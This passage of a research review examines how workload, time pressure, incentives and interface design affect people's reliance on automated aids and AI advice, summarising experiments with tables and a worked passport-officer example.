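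With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late or never. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. Judging by the activity logs, this may be because people who began without the model used the longer session to produce many more arguments that didn't overlap with the model's, while those who had it from the start produced hardly any more. Those who had it from the start also went back to the source documents less often once they had begun writing.

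This result counts against the assumption that people who rely on AI in a hurry will check it once they have time. The writers with 30 minutes had plenty of time to go back to the documents, but many of those who had seen the model's arguments first apparently saw no need to. However, an essay has no single right answer to accept or reject, so the result is not a measure of overreliance in the sense that applies to a passport.

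## What mental workload and competing tasks do to reliance

The officer can be overloaded even without a deadline. Researchers have raised people's workload either by making the main task harder, as blurred photos would for her, or by adding another task, such as monitoring a radio. These methods can have different effects because only the blurred photos would give her a reason to doubt her own judgement. This difference is partly why the results disagree.

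### More load, more reliance

Most of the older experiments found that people follow an aid more when they have more to do. Patton cites Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), Dixon and Wickens (2006) and McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) for this, and thinks it holds whether the load comes from the aided task or another one. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared an aid under high workload to a "concrete life preserver" that people in difficulty may cling to even when they would do better without it (cited in Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*).

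Daly's (2002) master's thesis for the US Air Force, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, seems to describe the experiment behind the 2004 paper. The Air Force worried that an enemy might tamper with the information on its commanders' screens. In a simulated command post, Daly varied people's trust in the automation and their task load. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but a high task load weakened this link.

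The two findings fit together if busy people use an aid whether or not they trust it. Suppose trusting officers follow the program in 80 per cent of disagreements on a quiet day and distrustful ones in 40 per cent, and that on a busy day the figures are 85 and 75 per cent. Average reliance rises from 60 to 80 per cent, while the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 10. A narrower gap counts against the idea that busy people fall back on trust as a shortcut, which would have widened it.

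Daly also cites a 1996 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people used automation more as checking unreliable information became more demanding, regardless of how unreliable the information was. The load came from the checking, so the cost-benefit view and the load view predict this result equally well.

### Studies in which the measures disagree

Other experiments found no change, or found that trust, use and monitoring changed in different ways. The table names the three workload studies in Patton's review and adds a fourth experiment, which *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites as evidence that trust rises with difficulty. A dash means neither source gives a result.

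| Effect of higher load | Trust | Use of the aid | Looking at the automated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues | Rose | Acted on alerts more, relied on silence less | – |
| Zhang and Yang (2017) | No change | No change | Fell |
| Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) | Fell | – | Fell |
| Sato and colleagues (2020) | Rose | – | – |

Patton had expected a clear pattern but called this one inconclusive. She had to leave out another study because the attempt to raise workload had changed neither people's performance nor their ratings.

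The most consistent result in the table is that people look at the automated task less when workload rises, but this is little evidence about reliance. Two of the three studies in the review raised the load of a separate task, which by itself leaves people less time to look at the automated one. The result from Chien and colleagues shows how an overall rate of agreement with the aid can hide an effect. If people act on alerts more often but accept the absence of an alert less often, the overall rate may hardly change.

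### Choosing whether to have the aid at all

The older experiments that found more reliance under load used an aid that was always on, so people decided only whether to follow it. Drivers with an automatic steering system first have to decide whether to switch it on. Two studies from 1995, by Riley and by Harris and colleagues, had suggested that difficulty doesn't affect this decision, but Riley changed several things at once and Harris and colleagues had only 10 participants. Patton therefore ran three larger experiments.

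The first used the warehouse task, in which the aid helped students dispatch trucks but not match barcodes. To raise the load, Patton made the barcodes from letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. Correct matches fell from 93 to 81 per cent, and the students' average workload rating rose from 3.33 to 3.55 out of 5. In the two conditions, 60 and 55 per cent of students switched the aid on, which is not a significant difference.

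Harder barcodes gave the students more to gain from the aid and also made them worse at dispatching trucks. But their confidence hardly changed, so they may not have noticed that the barcode task was hurting their dispatching. Rated workload rose by less than a quarter of a point, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of a heavier load.

In the second experiment, 50 participants searched for a hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, so the load came from the task that the aid assisted. They switched the aid on in 52 per cent of trials with 5 ships and 63 per cent with 20. That difference was significant (p = .03), but a test across all four levels was not (p = .13). Patton singled out the two extremes because the contrast between them was the most noticeable, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

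The third experiment used a larger contrast of 2, 15 or 28 other ships, and the effect was much clearer. Patton analysed data from 86 people, who all worked with 15 ships. Half of them chose whether to use the aid when there were 2 ships, and the other half when there were 28.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty, out of 5 | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
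| Trials with the aid switched on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

Use of the automation rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships, but the further rise at 28 was not significant. Trust hardly changed between 2 and 15 ships, so nearly all of the change in the last row came from people losing confidence in themselves. They seem to have judged themselves by the score on the screen. A guess is right a quarter of the time with 2 ships and almost never with 28. After correcting for guessing, accuracy was about the same at all three levels (50, 52 and 48 per cent).

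#### Difficulty or the feeling of difficulty

Patton designed the third experiment to test whether people respond to how hard a task is or to how hard they think it is. Half of the participants started with 2 ships and half with 28, and then both groups moved to 15. The 15 ships should have seemed harder to the group that had started with 2, but that group rated their difficulty at 3.97, compared with 4.15 for the other group. The difference was not significant and was opposite to the prediction. The experiment therefore held real difficulty constant but did not change perceived difficulty.

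The dissertation's abstract nevertheless states that perceived workload influenced use. Its evidence is that average ratings and average use rose together, as the table shows. But people who rated the task as harder did not use the aid more (r = −.009). In a regression that included all the variables, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, while perceived workload, perceived difficulty and trust did not.

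That regression may understate the effect of perceived difficulty. It assumes that every extra ship adds the same amount, although both use of the aid and difficulty ratings levelled off after 15 ships. If a hard task makes people doubt themselves and the doubt makes them switch the aid on, including self-confidence in the regression would also hide part of the effect of perceived difficulty. The near-zero correlation is harder to explain in these ways. An earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010), which Patton describes, gives better evidence that perceived difficulty matters. Telling people that a trial would be difficult made them agree with an automated system more often, though nobody checked whether they believed it.

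### When hard cases also defeat the aid

Blurred photos make the task harder for both the officer and the program. As Pharmer and colleagues point out, this difficulty can either increase or decrease her reliance on the program. She needs more help, but the program's help is worse, and she may stop accepting it if she notices the mistakes.

The researchers tested which effect is stronger by having 56 students steer a ship away from collisions. An aid recommended turning left or right, then the students chose a turn and saw a score. On hard problems the two turns were almost equally safe, so it was difficult to tell which was better. The researchers made the aid err more often on those problems, as a real aid probably would.

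| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were wrong | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| Recommendations that people followed | 80.6% | 73.4% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues predicted that people would follow the aid more on hard problems, but people followed it less. Part of the drop is good judgement, because the aid made more wrong recommendations on hard problems, and people followed about 57 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 75 per cent of the right ones. But people also seem to have followed correct recommendations less on hard problems than on medium ones, which good judgement can't explain.

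The researchers think the errors reduced compliance by lowering trust. They measured trust only once, at the end, so they could not see whether it was lower on hard problems. They also suggest that people were overconfident about problems they found hard. A third possibility is that people see little to lose by following their own preference when two turns are almost equally safe.

In Patton's second experiment, the aid also got worse as ships were added. By the end of a trial it was highlighting the hostile ship 89 per cent of the time with 5 ships and 62 per cent with 20, yet people tended to switch it on more. Both results can be right because the students in the collision task saw a score for each turn soon after the aid recommended one. In the ship-hunting task, nobody told people when the aid was wrong, so they could miss its decline even as they felt the task getting harder.

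### Workload recorded from the brain

The same task may be a heavy mental workload for one person and a light one for another, and stopping people to ask about their workload gives them another task. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity instead. Thirty-four people each picked one of four labels, such as "boat" or "dog", for each of 240 noisy pictures. They then saw an AI system's label, which was right 80 per cent of the time, and answered again.

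The researchers estimated workload from two brain rhythms while people were making their first choice:

Workload index = strength of theta waves at the front of the head ÷ strength of alpha waves further back

Theta waves tend to get stronger and alpha waves weaker as a task demands more. A computer sorted each person's trials into low and high workload, and its results agreed with the researchers' labels for easy and hard pictures 79 per cent of the time.

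When workload was low, people and the AI were each right on roughly 80 per cent of the pictures, and together they did better than either alone. When it was high, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI would have done by itself. They were much more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The researchers scored this as follows:

Self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ (right answers kept + switches to wrong advice)

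The odds of keeping a right answer rather than switching to wrong advice were a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload. If the officer resisted wrong advice 80 per cent of the time under low workload, odds a tenth as high would lower that to 29 per cent.

The score exaggerates the change somewhat. It counts a switch from one wrong answer to another, but it leaves out people who keep a wrong answer of their own. First answers are wrong more often on hard pictures, so the score would fall even if people gave way as readily as before. This can't explain the whole drop, because someone who guessed among the three labels the AI didn't choose would be right a third of the time, which would cut the odds to about a third, not a tenth.

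High workload did not significantly change how often people accepted right advice when their first answer was wrong, though they accepted it slightly less. So they had become worse at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which means *d* in the checking rule had fallen. They had not decided to leave hard pictures to the AI, which would have improved their results. Heatmaps showing which part of the picture the AI had used made no detectable difference at either workload level.

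This is good evidence that people overrely on an AI system when they find a decision hard, but it is weaker evidence about an officer with a radio, because the high workload came mostly from noisy pictures. To show how workload affects reliance when the pictures are clear, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to add a task while keeping the pictures the same.

### Busy stretches within one session

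A person's workload also rises and falls while the job stays the same. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes in 204 students acting as air traffic controllers in a simulation. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off, and watched for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other. The automation resolved conflicts for half of the students and only highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude for the other half. It missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups, and the students had to find and resolve those themselves.

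Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the two ratings before each missed conflict with the student's own average. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the conflict for each point their workload was above their average, and 1.36 times more likely for each point their trust was above their average.

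These figures are odds; in percentages, a student who would normally catch 80 per cent of the missed conflicts would catch about 70 per cent when her workload was a point higher than usual, and about 84 per cent when her trust was a point higher. Students who reported a higher workload than other students did not catch fewer conflicts overall, so a survey that compared students at a single point in time would not have shown the effect.

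The trust result does not fit well with the idea that people who trust automation stop monitoring it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students trusted the automation more when they could predict what it would do, and so knew better where it might fail. But they analysed workload and trust in separate models, so the trust result may partly reflect the effect of workload. Students may have trusted the automation more when their workload was low, which is also when they caught more conflicts.

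A missed conflict also doesn't prove reliance. A busy controller may overlook two aircraft because she took the automation's silence to mean there was no conflict, or because she was accepting a third aircraft at the time and would have overlooked them even without automation. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that worked by hand under the same traffic. The researchers also measured workload but didn't control it. An earlier study by the same team, with 102 students and the more powerful automation, found no effect of workload, but found that higher trust made people slower to step in.

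Too little work may also be a problem. Griffiths and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others in which automation that did more of the job lowered workload and improved routine performance, but left people worse at taking over when it failed. In Griffiths and colleagues' own study, students took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict when the automation normally resolved conflicts for them. These students reported slightly less workload than the other group, but the difference was not significant.

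### Why the findings diverge

Whether a heavier workload leads people to rely on an aid depends largely on whether the aid relieves that workload. An aid that finds hostile ships takes over the work that extra ships create, so people have an obvious reason to switch it on. The warehouse aid did not help with barcodes directly. It could have freed students from watching the trucks, but they had to think about both tasks together to see this. The aviators in the Army study seem to have made that connection, since they more often followed prompts to switch on automation when they rated their workload higher. Unlike the warehouse students, they had the advantage of prompts that showed when help would be useful.

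An aid can also add to workload. Patton cites research showing that people who can choose among several levels of automation have a higher workload and tend to pick one level and stay with it. In the study by Harris and colleagues, people who had trained for seven hours changed levels more often than newcomers, partly because switching took them less thought. Someone who is already busy may therefore leave a useful aid off for the same reason that the helicopter pilots avoided their autopilot. This may explain why workload has raised reliance more consistently when the aid is always on and getting its advice takes no effort.

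People may also fail to notice that they are overloaded. In a 2009 study by Horrey and colleagues, drivers rated driving with a second task as no harder than driving alone, although they drove significantly worse. A driver who thinks she is coping has no reason to look for help. She may still miss an aid's errors, because noticing them depends on how much attention she actually has. Load could then leave her decision to use an aid unchanged but make her overrely on it once it is on. Patton adds that people working at their limit may not be able to report their workload accurately afterwards, which would weaken any link between such ratings and behaviour.

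Outside the laboratory, reliance may cause the workload. Patton gives the example of drivers who switch on the automation so that they can eat breakfast on the way to work. They are busier than other drivers and rely on the automation more, but they took on the extra task because the car was steering. A survey would show that workload and reliance are correlated, and researchers could easily conclude that the workload caused the reliance. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns the workload.

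Cao (2026) registered a larger experiment of this kind, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, in August 2026. It is under way and due to end in February 2027. The plan is for about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States, to each solve eight reasoning problems with AI advice. Some problems will be easy and others difficult, and the advice will be right on some and wrong on others.

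The load will again come from the main task and not from an added one. The main outcome is how often people answer correctly, and the public registration mentions neither a first answer nor a condition without AI. The design can still show how readily people give way. Suppose someone would be right on a share *p* of the problems alone, and adopts the AI's answer in a share *s* of the cases where it differs from her own:

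Accuracy with right advice = p + (1 − p) × s

Accuracy with wrong advice = p × (1 − s)

Difference = s

A larger difference for difficult problems means that people gave way more readily on them, but only if people give way to right and wrong advice equally often. In that case, the extra mistakes they would have made alone don't affect the result. If they give way to right advice more often, as people with a low workload did in the picture experiment, the difference will grow with difficulty even if their willingness to give way has not changed.

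## Whether relying more under load is a sensible choice or a lapse

When the officer compares fewer faces on a busy day, she may have decided that checking is no longer worth the effort. If so, a larger reward for catching impostors, or an easier way to check, should lead her to check more. She may instead be accepting the program's answers out of habit without realizing it, in which case something has to interrupt the habit. Or she may trust the program too much and need only learn how often it is wrong. Researchers have tried all three kinds of remedy, but seldom on people who were short of time or attention.

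### Asking a chatbot and taking its answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that theories of automatic and deliberate thinking now need a third system, for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator.

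The participants solved seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short justification.

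In the first study, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77 out of 100, compared with 65).

Many of those who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 31.5 per cent for people whose chatbot was wrong, a drop of 14.3 points. The second group opened the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles, so the drop on those must have been about 27 points. If they would otherwise have been right as often as everyone else, they gave up nearly six in ten of their right answers,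 which is still a lot but well below 79.8 per cent.

The second study added a 30-second limit per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants. In the third study, 238 of 450 participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each one that was.

| | Right without the chatbot | Right with it available | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
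|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The last two columns cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the second and third studies, the first column comes from one puzzle per person for which the chatbot was unavailable.

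Without a bonus and feedback, people did slightly better with the chatbot than without it, even though it was wrong half the time. They were also wrong about half the time on their own, so deferring to it did not lower their accuracy on average. They may also have expected a chatbot to be good at such puzzles. Deferring was not a bad policy given how well they did alone, although it looks careless in individual cases.

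#### The 30-second limit

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not make them accept wrong advice more often. This counts against the simple idea that hurrying makes people surrender to the chatbot. But the limit also made the chatbot harder to use, because people had to consult it, read the reply and enter an answer before time ran out. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Like the helicopter autopilot, the chatbot took up time that people needed for the task.

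In an analysis that pooled the three studies, they nevertheless report that time pressure increased surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). That ratio compares following wrong advice with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle. Under the 30-second limit, successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent of the cases in which people had consulted a chatbot that gave wrong advice. Failed rejections, in which people gave a different wrong answer, rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent, so acceptance rose by only about 4 points. Most of the change came from people who resisted the chatbot but could not find the right answer in time.

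People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, and the time limit did not detectably change this relationship. If busy people used trust as a shortcut, the relationship should have been stronger under the limit. However, participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and the study could have detected only a fairly large change in the relationship.

#### The bonus and the feedback

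The bonus and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, rather than simply trusting it less. This was probably because they worked harder on the puzzles. Their accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot rose by almost 22 points.

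Shaw and Nave gave the same people both the bonus and the feedback, so their study can't separate the two effects. The bonus raised the stakes, which should matter if people choose how hard to check. The feedback could have broken a habit by showing people that their quick answers were wrong, or it could have shown them that the chatbot made mistakes. A study with four groups (bonus, feedback, both and neither) would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. Shaw and Nave also set no time limit, so their study cannot show whether the bonus and feedback work on people in a hurry.

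The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* come closer to testing the effect of stakes alone. Participants received six questions about small details in films, on which the AI was nearly always wrong, and could decline to answer. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. There is no mention of feedback on individual answers in the published procedure.

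In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically. People got 7 per cent of the questions right without the payments and 14 per cent with them. A comparable group without AI got 27 per cent right whether or not money was at stake. The payments therefore recovered about a third of the accuracy lost with the advice. The advice was the same in both cases, so the payments worked by making people overrule it more often. This is good evidence that people were not using all the judgement they had, and used more of it when money was at stake. But they may have looked up some answers, since the researchers did not record whether they did, and they had no other task competing for their attention.

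Most of the loss remained, but that is not necessarily a lapse. Ten cents is not much, and participants who thought the AI knew the films better than they did had little reason to overrule it.

### Penalties and deadlines

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied both stakes and time pressure in the same people. They asked 302 participants whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after showing them an AI's verdict, which was wrong on half of the reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of these rules:

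- They earned 50 cents for a right answer.
- They earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 80 cents for a wrong one.
- They earned 50 cents only if they gave the right answer within 30 seconds.

About a third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and the rest saw a short justification from ChatGPT, which could have written one for either verdict.

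Under the penalty, people spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. The cost-benefit view predicts this extra effort, but the effort did not clearly improve their choices. Among people who saw no explanation, resistance to wrong advice fell by 6 per cent. Those who saw ChatGPT's justifications resisted wrong advice less and accepted less right advice. Among those who saw highlighted words, the penalty increased acceptance of right advice and did not change resistance to wrong advice.

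Identifying such reviews is a poor test of whether higher stakes restore useful checking, because people can hardly do it. They are right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent they would get by guessing. They can therefore spend longer checking and still not know whether the AI is wrong.

Under the deadline, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have used the full 30 without losing the bonus. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But among people who saw ChatGPT's justifications, both resistance to wrong advice and acceptance of right advice fell significantly, which suggests they had become less selective, not just more willing to follow the AI.

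Haduong and Smith tested each kind of explanation with the penalty and with the deadline, but never with both at once. Their results therefore cannot show whether people in a hurry would have checked more carefully if a mistake had cost them money.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can rely on the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. In the first, the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the person asked for it. In the second, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the third, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them the AI was processing the image. Overall, forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

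That result does not show whether the overreliance was a habit. A person who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by not thinking, so the delay also gives them less reason to skip it. Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting advice and did not vary how busy people were. A forced wait might work much less well when the officer has other tasks and could spend it listening to the radio.

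*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a later version of cognitive forcing that uses partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. This counts against the view that only easier checking reduces overreliance, since a partial explanation leaves people more work than a full one.

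#### Answering first can backfire

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and predict which of 15 students would drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. People who answered before seeing its prediction accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw it immediately, the opposite of what the researchers expected from the forcing results. The odds were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise an acceptance rate of 40 per cent to 51.

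Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case became more open to the AI's view. Someone who has struggled with a hard case may be glad of a second opinion. But the result depends on only four students the AI was wrong about, participants had nothing at stake, and the study did not vary workload.

Slowing people down may still help under time pressure. Haduong and Smith cite a finding by Swaroop and colleagues that it could improve the performance of those who overrely. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found that the timing of advice made no difference to performance in a deepfake-detection task. Shaw, interviewed by Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, recommends that people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking form their own answer before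 consulting AI. That may be sound advice for keeping a skill, but the results of these experiments conflict on whether it prevents overreliance.

#### Showing advice only when there is a disagreement

The officer's program could also stay silent until she has answered, and speak up only if it disagrees. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people and an AI that was right on 92.5 per cent of pairs. For comparison, the same people judged other pairs with the AI's answer displayed beside the faces from the start. Expressed per 1,000 decisions, the errors were:

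| | Advice always shown | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted its wrong answer | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Selective advice more than halved the number of times people accepted a wrong answer they had seen. But 19 shared mistakes went through without any warning, so people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often overall (28 times versus 21).

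Kokje and colleagues also found that people rejected correct advice more often when they saw it only after a disagreement. Going by the published percentages, they rejected about 41 per cent of it, compared with 6 per cent when the advice was always on the screen. Much of that difference arises because selective advice appeared only on pairs where it contradicted them. Across all the pairs, people overruled the AI's correct answers less often with selective advice, as the table shows.

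They were also quite selective, switching in about 59 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and 16 per cent when it was wrong. Their final accuracy of 93.2 per cent was slightly above the AI's own, whereas assisted accuracy in the hurried face-matching experiment was not. However, their accuracy was not significantly better than when advice was always shown.

In another of their experiments, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer whenever they wanted it. They asked on only 27 per cent of pairs, and then followed the answer more readily than advice that was always shown. Overall accuracy did not change. People seem to have asked when they were unsure, which is sensible, but that is also when they are least able to notice a wrong answer.

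Participants worked at their own pace and had no other task. Under load, the officer's first answers would be worse, so she would disagree with the program more often and have to stop for more second decisions. She might also make the same mistakes as the program more often, with no disagreement to warn her.

### Making the advice easier to check

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people check more when checking is easy. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with a more complicated task. Their 193 participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two. Everyone saw the scores the aid had calculated, and half also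 saw how it had adjusted them for hazards such as thunderstorms. In this fuller display, an error appeared as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

| | Scores only | Scores and how the aid reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rejected wrong advice when the aid was 90% reliable | 67% | 65% |

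The extra information made the work faster and easier and helped people use good advice, but it did not help them reject bad advice. With it, participants rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations from an aid that was 65 per cent reliable, but only 65 per cent of those from the more reliable aid. That fits the cost-benefit view, since checking is worth less when errors are rare. But Gegoff and colleagues did not record where people looked, so some may have examined the numbers without understanding them. The experimenters measured workload but did not vary it, and everyone had plenty of time, with 60 seconds per mission.

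Transparency did not change people's trust in the aid either, although people trusted the more reliable aid much more. Another remedy is to correct trust directly. In an earlier face-matching experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, people followed an AI more when they were told it was more accurate, even though its actual performance stayed the same. Expectations therefore affect reliance, but telling an officer that a program is right 92 per cent of the time doesn't help the officer identify the 8 per cent of cases it gets wrong. Adding a score for how similar the two faces were did not reduce overreliance in that experiment or in two others.

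### Following too often or on the wrong cases

Remedies can change how often people follow advice without making them any better at choosing when to follow it. The decision-theoretic benchmark of Guo and colleagues measures the two problems as separate losses of score:

Loss from the rate of reliance = best possible score − best score at the person's own rate

Loss from poor selection = best score at the person's own rate − the person's actual score

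Suppose the officer and the program disagree on 100 pairs of photos. On 60 pairs the photos are blurred, and the program is right on 50 of them. On the other 40 the photos are sharp, and she is right on 30. Within each kind, she can't tell which of the program's answers are right, so her best policy is to follow the program on all the blurred pairs and her own judgment on all the sharp ones, which gives 80 right answers. She follows the program on 54 blurred pairs and 6 sharp ones on a quiet day, and on 48 blurred pairs and 32 sharp ones on a busy day.

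| | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which she follows the program | 60 | 80 |
| Best possible score | 80 | 80 |
| Best score at her rate | 80 | 70 |
| Her score | 73 | 56 |
| Loss from the rate of reliance | 0 | 10 |
| Loss from poor selection | 7 | 14 |

On the busy day, she relies on the program too much, but she loses more by no longer distinguishing blurred photos from sharp ones. Telling her to follow it less often would not get her to distinguish them again.

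Several results look like changes in which advice people followed. In the picture experiment with brain recordings, people under high workload gave up more right answers without accepting more right advice. Something similar happened under Haduong and Smith's deadline when people saw ChatGPT's justifications. The bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study had the opposite effect, widening the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice from about 8 to 34.5 percentage points.

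However, poor selection doesn't prove a lapse, because someone who decides that checking isn't worth the effort and accepts every answer also fails to separate good advice from bad. The benchmark leaves out the time and attention a check takes, so an officer who sensibly skips a demanding check still appears to have lost points. The benchmark also depends on what counts as her information. If the radio kept her from noticing that a photo was sharp, she may have chosen well given what she saw, even if the choice was bad given what was on the screen.

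### An experiment that could decide

Varying the officers' bonus and the radio independently, as proposed earlier, would go some way towards separating a choice from a lapse. Researchers would also have to vary the cost of checking, for example by making officers wait a shorter or longer time before an enlarged pair of photos opens. Unlike a path that turns blue at a wall, this would not make errors any easier to see. The checking rule and the earlier figures for a program that is right 92 per cent of the time give predictions for each combination, including these:

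| Desk | Loss from a wrong answer | Cost of a check | Average gain from checking | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 100 | 2 | 1.88 | Check |
| Busy | 100 | 2 | −1.56 | Rely |
| Busy | 1,000 | 2 | 2.40 | Check |
| Busy | 100 | 0.2 | 0.24 | Check |

If people rely on the program only where the table recommends it, they are probably weighing gains against losses. If they also stop checking at a busy desk when a mistake would lose them 1,000 points, they are passing up points. The case where people give up little by checking is a weaker test, because hardly anyone would notice a gain of 0.24 points.

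These figures are assumptions, so the experimenter would still need the comparison group that checks every pair. If busy people in that group earned more than busy people who were free to choose whether to check, the second group's failure to check would be a lapse or a misjudgement. If they earned no more, accepting the program's answers would have been reasonable, even if it looked careless.

A misjudgement and a lapse need different remedies, so an experiment could test which remedy works. Before each block, the experimenter could ask people how often they thought the program was right and how many of its errors they expected to catch, then tell half of them the true figures. If the figures restored checking, people had been choosing to check less because of wrong beliefs. If only a spell of manual work restored it, fading attention would be the better explanation. Collecting trust ratings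 at the same time would show whether trust helped explain checking beyond people's estimates of the program's accuracy.

Counting how often people opened the photos would not be enough. A busy officer offered a larger bonus might open every pair and still miss the differences, which would be a failure of attention rather than motivation.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because good programs make few mistakes. In each condition of the selective-advice experiment, each participant saw only three pairs on which the AI was wrong. A less accurate program would provide more data, but it would also make checking more worthwhile and so change the choice the experiment was meant to study.
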